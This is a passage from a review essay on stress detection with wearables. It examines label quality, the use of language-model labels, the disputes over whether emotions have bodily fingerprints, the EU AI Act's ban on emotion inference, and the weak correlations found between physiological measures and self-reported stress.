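Their remedy is to tell the program which tests share errors. Fu and colleagues similarly apply the formula only to sets of three indicators that the user believes are independent. A stress researcher would need a fourth indicator for this, such as a colleague's rating. If that rating has an $a$ of 0.5 and independent errors, then heart rate, self-report and the colleague's rating together give the correct 0.6 for heart rate, while any set with both sensors still gives 0.95. The conflict between these answers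 shows that some errors are shared.

It doesn't show which ones. The same six averages would appear if the sensors were excellent, with $a$ values of 0.95 and 0.63, and the wearer and colleague were both poor judges (0.32 each) who tended to make the same mistakes, perhaps because the colleague mostly repeated what the wearer had told him. Researchers have to use their knowledge of how the measures work to choose between these two explanations. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* likewise advises specifying the dependent tests in advance where possible. The choice can change the estimates substantially. When Keddie and colleagues reanalysed real tests for the infection melioidosis in 320 patients, they estimated that the culture test detected between 60% and 74% of infected patients, depending on which errors they allowed to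 be related.

Combining several indicators estimates whatever they have in common, which may not be stress. For pulse, sweating and pupil width, the common factor is more likely to be arousal, so the combined estimate could be accurate for arousal and still mislead anyone who calls it "stress". Pooling therefore works best for measures that have as little as possible in common besides stress, but researchers often find that such measures are only loosely related.

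### Pooled and spread labels in practice

Full weak supervision is rare in stress research. In a related field, *Pain Recognition With Electrocardiographic Features in Postoperative Patients* used Snorkel to label heart recordings. Patients rated their pain only after certain activities, and only recordings within 5.5 seconds of a rating received it as a label. Snorkel used rules to label the rest. The researchers used the added data for both training and testing, and report better performance in validation. Part of that gain may be agreement with the rules, which also produced some of the test labels.

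*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes a pooled indicator of mental workload. The researchers measured performance, behaviour and bodily signals, and kept the measures that changed significantly with the demands of the task. They dropped heart-rate variability because it didn't change enough. They then combined the remaining measures in a Bayesian network, a probabilistic model that updates its estimate of workload as readings arrive. This selection improves the indicator if task demand is the right standard. But it might exclude a measure because it picks up differences in effort between two people doing the same task, so the pooled indicator still partly defines load as task difficulty, as a difficulty label does.

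Stress researchers increasingly use semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled recordings with many unlabelled ones. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Wearable-based Momentary Stress Detection in the Wild* (Yu and Sano, 2023) used two datasets from daily life. In one, 45 people wore a chest patch and a wristband for about nine days and answered a stress question ten times a day, which gave 2,494 answers for about 480,000 minutes of recordings. The other had 1,229 answers from 212 people in a high-stress workplace.

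They made three changes to ordinary training. First, they copied each answer to nearby minutes, reasoning that stress usually takes minutes to fade. Second, they trained a network to compress and reconstruct unlabelled signals so that it learned their usual shapes. Third, they penalised the model if its output changed when they slightly distorted a recording. They used only the unlabelled recordings that most resembled the labelled ones, because otherwise much of the extra data would have come from sleep. The table gives accuracy on people who weren't in the training data.

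| Method | 45 people | 212 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Always output the commoner label | 55.0% | 50.5% |
| Train on labelled recordings only | 53.3% | 52.8% |
| Also copy answers to nearby minutes | 57.9% | 54.6% |
| Also use unlabelled recordings | 63.4% | 59.6% |

The unlabelled data helped, but the result is modest and didn't carry over from one data set to the other. A model trained on one and tested on the other reached an average F1 of 0.48 to 0.50, compared with about 0.46 for random guessing.

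Yu and Sano also tested a popular shortcut in which a model labels new data and only its high-confidence labels are kept. Labels above 90% confidence were right more than 95% of the time for physical activities such as walking, but matched self-reports less than 60% of the time for stress. A model's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which of its stress labels to trust.

*Relieving the burden of intensive labeling for stress monitoring in the wild* (Başaran, Can and colleagues, 2024) reached 77% with 14 students who wore a wristband for a week. The students rated five emotions every three hours, and the total decided whether the whole session counted as "stress". The researchers then hid most of the labels and used an algorithm called label propagation to restore them. It treats each second of data as a point, links points with similar readings, and passes labels along the links. It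 recovered 72% of the stressed seconds with 20% of the labels, but only 47% with 5%.

There are two reasons to doubt the 77%. First, about 73% of the labels were "relaxed". Başaran and colleagues balanced the classes, but their test set of 651,600 seconds is about 30% of the data before balancing. If it kept the original mix, a program that always output "relaxed" would have scored about 73%. Second, they don't report keeping each session entirely within either the training or the test data. One answer labels up to 10,800 consecutive seconds, so an algorithm that matches similar readings could succeed by recognising the session.

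In both studies, every label still starts as a self-report, so spreading an answer over more minutes also spreads any error in it. If a person hides stress at noon, the label for 12:05 will be wrong too. *GazeMind* (2026), which estimates cognitive load from eye movements, illustrates how hard such errors are to test for. The study interpolated occasional spoken reports to produce a label for every second. It then checked the system by scoring it only at the moments with real reports and by randomly moving some labels to a neighbouring level, and found it robust. But random changes imitate independent errors, which tend to cancel out, rather than a consistent bias such as always reporting a lower load than one feels.

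### Labels written by language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also supply votes. Most work using them this way concerns emotion or depression in text rather than stress in sensor data. The value of their labels for the hidden-state approach depends on whether anyone has checked those labels against something other than another reader's impression.

Some emotion labels describe invented scenarios, so there is no person to ask what they felt. *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (2026) used a model to write short scenarios and, in the same step, the correct emotion for each. The paper describes the labels as consistent by construction. The researchers reviewed a subset and had two people judge whether the labels suited the scenarios. These checks can catch careless labels, but because nobody felt the emotions, they test how well the model follows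 shared ideas about feelings.

Other checks compare the model with human readers. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people reviewed a model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 fragments of text and agreed with them 70–80% of the time. Agreement fell only slightly when they worked without seeing the model's labels, though this took about 50% longer. The blind version is the better test because people tend to accept suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that labels people had made by reviewing a model's suggestions inflated scores in a subjective task with 20 possible labels. It also found that two models, GPT-4 and Llama, agreed with each other more than either did with people. Against labels from people who worked unaided, GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 and Llama 0.44, while Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels.

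A stronger check uses people's own reports. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate people's scores on the PHQ-9, a 0-to-27 depression questionnaire, from their conversations with a mental-health chatbot. Few of the 3,111 people with questionnaire scores for training had mild symptoms, so the researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate scores for people who hadn't filled in the questionnaire and kept those with low estimates. They tested every version of the model on the questionnaire scores of 422 other people.

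Claude's labels alone raised the average error from 4.07 to 4.26 points, but lowered it from 4.67 to 4.49 when each band of severity counted equally. Adding labels from successive versions of the researchers' own model reduced the two errors to 3.96 and 4.26. Giving more weight to the rare scores, without any new labels, reduced the second error almost as much, to 4.31, but the first was 4.26.

Tieleman and colleagues also had a language model look for conversations that contradicted people's questionnaire answers. It found direct contradictions for 10.1% of people, and for 33.3% of those with the lowest scores. They treat these as signs of noise in the questionnaire, which is plausible, since some people answer carelessly. But a person may also describe a bad week to a chatbot and still answer the questionnaire honestly, so a contradiction alone doesn't show which indicator is wrong.

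For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 people submitted 729 of their own social media posts and marked the emotions in each from a list of 27, plus "neutral". Six strangers and five language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled the same posts. Measured against the writers' own labels, the models' majority label had an average F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.32 for strangers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer and 0.28 for other strangers. Agreement beyond chance ranged from 0 to 0.45 across the emotions, where 1 is perfect agreement. Newer models may do better, but much of what a writer feels may not be in the post.

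The language models also generally agreed with each other more than the human annotators did, partly because the models were more accurate. But they probably learned from much of the same text and they read the same post, so they are likely to misread it in the same way. If a researcher put three of them into the three-indicator formula, their shared mistakes would raise their estimated accuracy. If she added the writer's own label, it could come out as the least reliable of the four.

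## The case that these signals cannot identify the state

Sceptics, many of them emotion researchers, accept that stress changes the body but doubt that anyone can infer stress from those changes. They argue that pulse, sweat and skin temperature respond to stress much as they respond to other things. If they are right, better questions, thresholds and ways of pooling would improve the labels but would not make stress identifiable from these signals.

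### From body to mind

The Trier test shows that stress raises heart rate, but a stress detector relies on the reverse inference, from a raised heart rate to stress. That inference is invalid (it affirms the consequent) because heart rate can rise for other reasons. Before collecting any data, Bosch predicted that a hard memory task and physical exertion would both raise heart rate, lower RMSSD and speed up breathing. If she was right about the mechanisms, none of these changes alone could show which of the two had happened.

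The psychologists John Cacioppo and Louis Tassinary examined when the backward step is legitimate in *Inferring Psychological Significance From Physiological Signals* (1990). They sorted bodily signs by whether the sign goes with one mental state or with several, and by whether the link holds only in a particular setting or everywhere:

| | Link holds in a particular setting | Link holds everywhere |
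|---|---|---|
| Sign goes with several states | outcome | concomitant |
| Sign goes with one state only | marker | invariant |

A raised pulse during a mock interview is an outcome, meaning that the situation does cause it but many other things can too. A marker supports an inference from body to mind only in the setting where researchers established the link, while an invariant supports it in any setting. A watch that reports stress all day, wherever the wearer is, uses an outcome as if it were an invariant.

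In practice a sign is rarely exclusive to one state, so the useful question is how strongly it favours that state. Bayes' rule gives the answer. With $S$ for stress, $\bar S$ for no stress and $R$ for a raised heart rate,

$$P(S\mid R)=\frac{P(R\mid S)\,P(S)}{P(R\mid S)\,P(S)+P(R\mid \bar S)\,P(\bar S)}$$

Suppose stress raises the heart rate in 80% of stressed minutes, both in a laboratory and on an ordinary day. In the laboratory everyone sits still, and half the minutes are stressful by design. On the ordinary day, stress is rarer, and people also climb stairs, drink coffee and laugh. The figures are invented:

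| | Laboratory | Ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes with stress | 50% | 10% |
| Heart rate raised, if stressed | 80% | 80% |
| Heart rate raised, if not stressed | 5% | 25% |
| Chance of stress, given a raised heart rate | 94% | 26% |

Stress has the same effect on the heart in both columns. Yet the same heart reading is nearly conclusive evidence of stress in one column, while inferring stress from it is wrong about three times in four in the other.

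Now suppose that stress always raised the heart rate, so that 80% became 100%. On the ordinary day, the chance of stress given a raised heart rate would rise only from 26% to 31%. Another experiment confirming that stress raises heart rate therefore adds little. The inference is weak because heart rate often rises without stress, and laboratory studies usually include only one or two of the many other causes, such as the funny films in WESAD.

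A normal reading is more informative. On the ordinary day, it lowers the chance of stress from 10% to about 3%. A device with this sensor would be better at ruling out stress in a given minute than at detecting it.

Engineers reply that they combine heart rate with other signals. A fast pulse, cool fingers and a step count of zero may seldom occur together without stress. Emotion researchers have long disputed whether mental states come with distinctive combinations of signals, and they have far more data on the question than stress-detection researchers do.

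### Fingerprints or populations

According to what its critics call the classical view, each emotion has its own pattern of activity in the involuntary nervous system, like a fingerprint. Anger would have a different pattern from fear. The pattern for one emotion can vary, but the variation comes from something other than the emotion, such as how the experimenter provoked it or the person's efforts to control it.

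Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, tested this view by combining 202 laboratory studies in which researchers provoked emotions in healthy adults and recorded bodily responses such as heart rate, breathing and sweating. Average increases appeared in 59.4% of the measures across emotion categories, but the pattern of increases did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another.

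Responses also varied within a single emotion. For 54% of the average effects, at least 30% of the variation between results came from something other than chance differences between samples. How researchers provoked the emotion, such as by showing a film or asking people to imagine a scene, explained little of this variation. The effects shrank further when Siegel and colleagues corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

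This analysis did not cover stress, and most stress detectors have an easier task than distinguishing anger from fear, because they only have to separate stress from everything else. Bodily changes occur across many emotions, which helps in detecting that a person is having some emotional response but makes it harder to identify that response as stress rather than anger, fear or delight.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist and one of the paper's senior authors, explains the missing fingerprints with her theory of constructed emotion, in which an emotion category is a population of varied events that people group together for some purpose. She compares this to Darwin's account of a species as a collection of differing individuals with no ideal type. The body prepares for whatever the person is doing or about to do, and people do different things when angry. Someone who shouts needs more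 oxygen than someone who freezes, so their hearts behave differently even though both are angry.

On Barrett's account in *Variation is the norm*, the same person can have different bodily responses in the same emotion on different occasions. She writes that the findings don't make emotions an illusion or bodily responses random. Applied to stress, her account suggests that a surgeon holding her hands steady and a courier running late could both be stressed while their bodies respond very differently. Something else would have to make each case an instance of stress, such as the person's own understanding of the situation, which a wristband can't measure.

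Siegel and colleagues argue that a successful classifier doesn't reveal a bodily state that all instances of an emotion share. Machine learning programs have often identified emotions from bodily signals with better than chance accuracy, which seems to be evidence of such a state. But they argue that a program may rely on a statistical summary that fits no actual case, just as the average middle-class American family had 3.13 members in 2014 though no real family did.

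Suppose every stressed minute brings exactly one of three changes (a faster pulse, sweatier skin or cooler fingers), each equally often, and calm minutes bring none. A program that outputs "stress" whenever it finds at least one change is then always right. Averaged over all stressed minutes, each change appears at a third of its full size, a pattern found in no single minute.

Siegel and colleagues also point to two experiments, by Stephens and colleagues (2010) and by Kragel and LaBar (2013), that used the same music and film clips to provoke emotions. In both, programs told the emotions apart, but the patterns that worked in one experiment did not match those that worked in the other. This mismatch is hard to attribute to how the emotions were provoked, since the method was identical.

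### The case for differentiated patterns

Kreibig read the literature differently. Her 2010 review of 134 publications, *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion*, found considerable differences between emotions in their bodily patterns, especially when she separated subtypes. Sadness with crying, for instance, had a different pattern from sadness without it. Siegel and colleagues cite her review as a case for fingerprints, but give more weight to analyses that, like theirs, combine effect sizes.

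The two results are closer than they look. If patterns become clearer as the categories become narrower, a defender of fingerprints can say that "sadness" was too coarse a label, and Barrett can say that crying makes its own demands on the body, as her account predicts. They still disagree about whether the subtypes are versions of one underlying bodily state. Either way, the finding suggests that "stress" may be too coarse a label for a model to learn, and that "giving a speech under criticism" may be narrow enough.

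Some defenders of the classical view offer another explanation for weak results. Robert Levenson has proposed that laboratory methods, such as showing people still pictures, provoke emotions too weak to show their patterns. This could be true of photographs, and strong everyday emotions are hard to study. But the explanation fits stress detection poorly, because its clearest results come from the laboratory and its accuracy usually drops in daily life.

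The most practical reply is to accept the point about fingerprints and argue that a detector needs only a usable difference, for one person in one kind of setting. In the example with the three changes, the program worked perfectly without any common bodily state. A meta-analysis averages over people and situations, so it could miss a regularity that holds for one person. If Ana's fingers always cool before a difficult meeting, her watch can learn this even if Ben's fingers never cool.

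Bayes' rule partly supports the reply. Suppose the device reports only while its wearer is sitting at a desk, and compares each reading with that person's own past readings at the desk. If this cut the share of unstressed minutes with a raised heart rate from 25% to 5%, the chance of stress given a raised heart rate would rise from 26% to 64%, even if the wearer were stressed in only 10% of minutes. That is a large improvement, but more than a third of the alarms would still be false.

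There is little evidence that such personal regularities are common outside laboratories. *Personalized Stress Detection Using Biosignals from Wearables*, a review of detectors fitted to the individual, lists 13 suitable public data sets. Researchers collected nine of them in laboratories and only two in real life. The average data set has 42 participants with an average age of 25. Fitting a model to one person also requires labels from that person, and if these are the person's own ratings, the problems with self-reports also affect the model.

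Another meta-analysis may not settle the theoretical dispute. When van Heijst and colleagues tried to reconcile the two approaches, defenders of Barrett's theory replied in *The theory of constructed emotion* that the theories are "intrinsically irreconcilable" and need different methods of evaluation. Engineers can test whether a particular detector works for particular people in a particular place without waiting for the dispute to be resolved.

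### Calling it arousal, narrowing the claim or dropping the category

One remedy is to rename the output. In *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (2025), Google researchers describe Body Response, an algorithm they trained on the Trier test. They note that events people judge positively produce bodily changes similar to those of acute stress, and they accordingly use "arousal" in the title. That name fits the evidence better, since the algorithm can correctly detect arousal during both a wedding toast and a tax audit. However, the researchers also describe the algorithm as identifying "acute physiological stress responses", which readers could easily take as the stronger claim that it detects stress.

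Rott and colleagues complain that researchers who ignore physical activity mistake a walk to the coffee shop for mental stress. They say this confusion contributes to the concept of arousal becoming what the psychologist David Sander described as "worse than useless". The phrase comes from the title of Sander's 2025 article in *Emotion Review*, *Is "Arousal," as a Scientific Concept, Worse than Useless?* His title is a question about the whole concept, whereas Rott and colleagues keep the concept and use the phrase against one careless way of labelling.

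In the same journal, *Arousal May Not Be Anything to Get Excited About* (Smith, Woodard and Pollak, 2024) reviews criticisms that arousal is ambiguous and that the evidence for its role in emotion is mixed. If arousal is a single general state of activation, its signs should rise and fall together. But in Bosch's experiment skin conductance responded to the memory task and heart rate did not reliably do so, so the two sensors could lead to different conclusions about whether her participants were aroused. A comment in the journal, *Arousal: Reports of Its Demise May Be Premature*, defends the concept, arguing that early theorists already had a more complex idea of arousal than critics recognise, and that modern versions can take account of how the brain and the rest of the body interact.

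A wristband that claims only to measure arousal still needs testing, because it can measure arousal badly. Roos and Slavich point out that skin conductance is less valid when measured at the wrist than at the fingertips or palms, and that companies make many choices, often undisclosed, in producing the supposedly objective figures researchers receive. The most defensible label would name the signal itself, as in "skin conductance above your usual level", but the wearer would then have to work out what that means.

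Another remedy is to keep the word "stress" but restrict the claim to the setting where researchers tested it. In Cacioppo and Tassinary's terms, this presents the reading as a marker. A company could claim that its device distinguishes mental arithmetic under criticism from quiet rest in seated adults who have not just exercised. The restricted claim is honest, but the product must then detect when its wearer has left that setting. A motion sensor can detect that the wearer has stood up, but no sensor on a wristband can detect that the wearer has just received a marriage proposal.

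The most radical remedy is to drop the category and predict something that researchers can observe directly, such as whether a driver will miss a signal or what a person will answer on a questionnaire. Researchers can build a model that predicts missed signals without a theory of stress, and they can count its errors. But they would lose a common term for related findings, which is why Epel and colleagues object to abandoning the word. Barrett's theory doesn't require dropping the category, because a category can be real and useful to the people who apply it even if its members share no bodily pattern. Her theory does imply that bodily signals alone can't sort events into the category.

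### The European Union's ban on inferring emotions

Doubts about validity have also influenced legislation. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Since 2 February 2025 the ban has applied both to companies that sell such systems and to the employers and schools that use them. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban, but the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over its interpretation.

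The Act's preamble gives scientific reasons for the ban, including the "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" of such systems. Cacioppo and Tassinary also classified bodily signs by specificity and generality. The preamble adds that emotion recognition can lead to discrimination and intrude on privacy, dignity and freedom of thought, and that workers and students are poorly placed to refuse it. A more accurate detector would therefore resolve only some of these objections.

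The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which the European Commission interprets broadly enough to include heartbeats and electrocardiograms. It therefore applies to an employer who infers emotions from chest-strap data, but not to one who analyses the tone of a written text. The sceptics would recognise the guidelines' distinction between noting that an employee is smiling, which is not emotion recognition, and concluding that the employee is happy, which is.

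Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so a system that warns a pilot or driver of tiredness is allowed. Stress is harder to classify because the preamble doesn't include it among its examples of emotions, such as anger, excitement and satisfaction, or among its examples of physical states. But the list of emotions is open-ended, and the Commission wants it read broadly. The Commission also states that general monitoring of stress levels at work doesn't qualify for the medical or safety exceptions. A system to detect burnout or depression at work also remains banned. The Commission evidently regards such monitoring as inferring emotions.

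A fatigue monitor and a stress monitor may use the same pulse and skin conductance signals, yet the fatigue monitor is legal in a lorry cab and the stress monitor may not be. If the sceptics are right that these signals can't separate the two states, the legal difference rests on what the maker says the output means. The Commission warns companies not to evade the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude". It is unclear whether the label "arousal" would be accepted, especially as excitement is on the list of emotions.

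Outside work and education, emotion recognition remains legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk and requires transparency towards the people it is used on. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the Council gave final approval at the end of June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The changes keep the law's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release. They also delay some compliance requirements, simplify duties for smaller organisations and widen restrictions on sexual deepfakes (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*, November 2026). The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education still stands.

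## How far the different measures agree

If a job interview, a racing pulse and a feeling of pressure all reflect one state, they should occur together. Averaged over a group, they usually do. It is harder to show that the people whose bodies react most also feel most stressed, or that a person's pulse is higher at the moments they report as stressful. These individual comparisons matter more than the averages because a training label describes one person at one moment.

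### In the laboratory

The measures are most likely to agree in the Trier test, because everyone faces the same stressor and researchers can collect saliva, record heartbeats and ask for ratings in a single session. Man, Shao and colleagues, in *Multi-systemic evaluation of biological and emotional responses*, combined 61 studies of the test in healthy people and found that cortisol and negative mood were the most sensitive markers of acute stress. Yet the people whose cortisol rises most are often not the ones who feel worst. Campbell and Ehlert (2012), in *Acute psychosocial stress*, reviewed 49 studies that reported how bodily and emotional responses to the test were related, and found that cortisol and felt stress correlated significantly in only about a quarter of them.

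Small studies often miss a weak link, so a count of significant results can hide one. If the true correlation were 0.26 and every study had 25 participants, about 24% of the studies would find a significant correlation, compared with 5% if there were no link. Campbell and Ehlert's result could therefore come from a weak link in every study, or from a strong link in some studies and none in others. They suggest several reasons why studies might differ, including how researchers asked about feelings.

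*Multimodal stress assessment* (Ringgold, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.26 between cortisol and a 24-item stress questionnaire. The study's 105 healthy young adults took the Trier test on one day and a friendly version, with warm judges and easy sums, on another. Cortisol, heart rate and questionnaire scores all responded more strongly to the Trier test than to the friendly version. The table gives the correlations between people's responses to the Trier test, with a range for heart rate because the researchers measured it separately during preparation, speech and arithmetic.

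| | Cortisol | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, total score | 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| Worry | 0.28 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.34 | −0.02 to 0.09 |
| Distress | 0.08 | 0.13 to 0.34 |
| Negative mood | 0.01 | −0.11 to 0.01 |
| Heart rate | 0.53 to 0.56 | |

Cortisol and heart rate correlated with each other about twice as strongly as cortisol did with the questionnaire total, and about three times as strongly as heart rate did with that total. Cortisol correlated with worrying about other people's opinions and thinking about oneself, but hardly at all with feeling irritated or sad. Ringgold and colleagues calculated more than 400 correlations, so a few of the significant ones are probably due to chance.

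Posture may explain part of the agreement between heart rate and cortisol, because the half of participants who stood during the test had higher heart rates and cortisol than the half who sat. Sex probably weakened the agreement between cortisol and the questionnaire, since women reported more stress while men's cortisol rose more. Another bodily measure, the salivary enzyme alpha-amylase, which researchers use as a sign of sympathetic nerve activity, did not correlate significantly with cortisol, heart rate or the questionnaire.

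*Inverse association between stress induced cortisol elevations and negative emotional reactivity* (2023) reports that, among 68 adults who took the Trier test, those whose cortisol rose more tended to have a smaller negative emotional reaction. Other evidence suggests that cortisol protects mood during acute stress. If so, cortisol and negative emotion could be part of the same stress response and still move in opposite directions.

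### In daily life

Agreement is weaker outside the laboratory. Vaessen, Rintala and colleagues (2021), in *The association between self-reported stress and cardiovascular measures in daily life*, reviewed studies that compared heart measures with self-reports. Only 35% of the analyses showed the expected association, even counting results that just missed significance.

Martinez, Grover and colleagues (2022), in *Alignment Between Heart Rate Variability From Fitness Trackers and Perceived Stress*, gave fitness trackers to 657 information workers for eight weeks. The researchers texted them once a day, at 8 a.m., noon or 4 p.m., to ask them to rate their current stress from 1 to 5, and received 14,695 answers. They tried to predict these answers from heart-rate variability over periods ranging from five minutes to 24 hours. On average, the models explained 1% of the variance in the answers.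 The most predictive period, 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., explained 2.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15.

Even the 2.2% would be hard to achieve in a live stress monitor because, for a rating given at 8 a.m., the whole ten-hour period comes after the rating. The workers reported little stress, which makes any link harder to detect. About 71% of their ratings were a 1 or a 2, and 5% were a 4 or a 5.

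To test whether the question had missed the stressful moments, Martinez and colleagues went back to 327 of the same people about a year later and asked them every afternoon for a week when the most stressful part of their day had started and ended. Heart-rate variability during that part of the day explained 2.2% of the variance, less than the 3.2% for the whole working day. Knowing when the stress occurred didn't help, though people may have misremembered the times, and a short recording gives a noisier estimate of heart-rate variability than a long one.

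More sensors help somewhat. *Toward Robust Stress Prediction in the Age of Wearables* (Booth, Vrzakova and colleagues, 2022) combined a wearable with data on location, phone use and surroundings for 606 information workers, and tested its models on people who were not in the training data. The best predictions correlated at about 0.25 with the workers' ratings, or about 6% of the variance. The two studies share several authors and probably many participants, so they do not independently confirm each other.

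Booth and colleagues also try to explain why statistical studies find weak links while machine-learning papers report high accuracy. The statistical studies usually keep the full range of people's ratings, whereas the machine-learning papers sort the ratings into a few classes, and papers that use the fewest classes tend to report the best results.

There was almost no agreement in the largest comparison with a commercial stress score. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) used data from a Leiden University project that aims to predict depression in students. For three months, students wore a Garmin watch and rated the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7 four times a day. Of 1,193 students, 730 had enough data for the stress comparison. The watch uses heart rate, heart-rate variability and movement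 to calculate a stress score between 0 and 100, but the manufacturer hasn't fully disclosed the formula.

When students rated their stress one point higher than usual, the watch's score was 0.49 points higher on average. Going from the lowest answer to the highest would therefore correspond to a rise of about three points. By comparison, the score was about 23 points higher in the evening than in the morning. In standardised units the association was 0.026, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Siepe and colleagues also matched watch data to answers in 15 ways, using periods from 15 minutes to four hours before, around or after each answer. None gave a difference of more than 0.67 points for each one-point rise in rated stress.

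The number of points per step varied widely between students, with a standard deviation of 1.29. If it was normally distributed, as the analysis assumes, about 35% of students had lower watch scores when they felt more stressed.

The hours of sleep recorded by the same watches had a standardised association of 0.26 with the students' ratings of how well they had slept, ten times the figure for stress. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) found that the stress score of this model of watch is an indicator of mental stress, although heart rate is a better one.

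Siepe and colleagues found that about 57% of the scores were 25 or lower, which Garmin classes as "no stress", and that the distribution had an artificial break at 25. This pattern may have weakened the link. They speculate that Garmin wants to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed. They also cite a study in which the stress score rose after vaccination even in people who reported no side effects, so the watch may have detected a bodily response that its wearers could not feel.

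### One set of signals, two sets of labels

The choice of label also affects how well a model appears to work. In *How Laboratory Experiments Can Be Exploited for Monitoring Stress in the Wild*, Can, Gokay and colleagues (2020) gave 14 students Empatica wristbands, put them through a Trier test, and then had them wear the wristbands for 12 hours a day over a week. The laboratory recordings had two sets of labels, one from the schedule and one from a questionnaire. The daily-life recordings had only questionnaire labels. Like the one Başaran and colleagues used, the questionnaire asked about five emotions, such as anger and cheerfulness, but not about stress.

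Half of the laboratory data counted as "stress" according to the schedule, but only 28.5% did according to the questionnaire, so the two sets of labels must have disagreed on at least a fifth of the data. The table shows the best accuracy for each combination in the main tests.

| Training data | Training labels | Test data and labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Schedule | Laboratory, schedule | 82.9% |
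| Laboratory | Questionnaire | Laboratory, questionnaire | 94.4% |
| Daily life | Questionnaire | Daily life, questionnaire | 71.4% |
| Laboratory | Schedule | Daily life, questionnaire | 71.8% |
| Laboratory | Questionnaire | Daily life, questionnaire | 74.6% |

Can and colleagues conclude that questionnaire labels work better than schedule labels, and that training models on laboratory data improves stress detection in daily life. The first conclusion is plausible but rests on only 56 questionnaire answers from the laboratory, of which about 16 counted as "stress".

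The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. About 73% of the daily-life data was "relaxed", and the researchers say they removed surplus relaxed examples to balance the classes. But nearly all the scores for the laboratory-trained models match whole numbers of sessions out of 241 (71.78%, for example, is 173 of 241), while those for the models trained on heart and skin data from daily life match whole numbers out of 126 (71.4% is 90 of 126). This suggests that the researchers balanced the classes only when testing the models trained on daily-life data. If so, a program that always output "relaxed" would have scored about 73% in the test of the laboratory-trained models and 50% in the other, and the 71.4% is a better result than the 74.6%.

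Some models trained on schedule labels did much worse. Those using only heart-rate variability matched 34% to 58% of the daily-life labels. At 34%, a model must have labelled more than half the relaxed sessions "stress". The heart patterns that distinguished the interview from rest seem to have been common in everyday life, even when students didn't report feeling bad.

### How one state can produce low correlations

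Two measures of the same state can correlate poorly, partly because they respond at different speeds. In the Cambridge experiment, cortisol peaked so late that the worst of the feeling may already have passed. Martinez and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which self-reported stress correlated with heart rate and cortisol only when people rated it during the task. Ringgold and colleagues asked for ratings before and after the test, so they may have underestimated the agreement. But a delay can't explain much of the gap between heart measures and feelings, because heart rate responds within seconds, and Siepe and colleagues found little agreement over any of the periods they tried.

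Comparing different people can also hide a link that exists within each person. Suppose Ana's pulse is 60 when she rates her stress 1 and 70 when she rates it 3, while Ben's is 80 and 90 for the same ratings. Within each person, pulse and rating agree perfectly, but the correlation across all four readings is only 0.45 because Ben's pulse is always higher. Siepe and colleagues removed this problem by measuring each person's change from their usual level. That correction doesn't help if people's bodies respond differently to the same feeling. *Using sensors to monitor and predict momentary feelings* reports that the links between sensor readings and feelings differed substantially between people, and that models fitted to one person did significantly better than models fitted to a group.

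A person's view of whether stress is harmful or can be useful, which psychologists call "stress mindset", may cause some of these differences. Meegahapola, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Mindset Matters*, linked mindset to differences in wearable signals and used it to improve stress detection. Their study was small, exploratory and confined to the laboratory, but it suggests that identical readings from two people may need different interpretations.

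Finally, random errors in both measures lower the correlation between them. Write each observed score as a true value plus a random error, $X=T_X+e_X$ and $Y=T_Y+e_Y$. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from the true values:

$$\rho_X=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(T_X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they don't change how $X$ and $Y$ vary together, but they do make each one vary more. The observed correlation therefore shrinks:

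$$r_{XY}=r_{T_XT_Y}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

Suppose the true correlation between bodily and felt stress is 0.6, and the reliability is 0.5 for a single question and 0.6 for a wristband reading. The observed correlation would be $0.6\times\sqrt{0.5\times0.6}$, or about 0.33. Taken at face value, this would imply that bodily and felt stress share about 11% of their variance, when they actually share 36%.

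The table applies the formula in reverse, using these invented reliabilities. Its last column gives the share of cases that two measures would label the same if researchers split each measure at its median. For scores that follow a bell curve, this share is $\tfrac12+\arcsin(r)/\pi$, and guessing would give 50%.

| Measures compared | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|
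| Cortisol and questionnaire (Ringgold) | 0.26 | 0.47 | 58% |
| Several sensors and daily rating (Booth) | 0.25 | 0.46 | 58% |
| Heart-rate variability and daily rating (Martinez) | 0.15 | 0.27 | 55% |
| Watch score and momentary rating (Siepe) | 0.026 | 0.05 | 51% |

Unreliable measures could therefore hide a moderate link in the laboratory and perhaps in Booth and colleagues' data, but not plausibly a strong one in the smartwatch data. For a true correlation of 0.6 to appear as 0.026, both measures would need a reliability of about 0.04, meaning they would be almost entirely noise.

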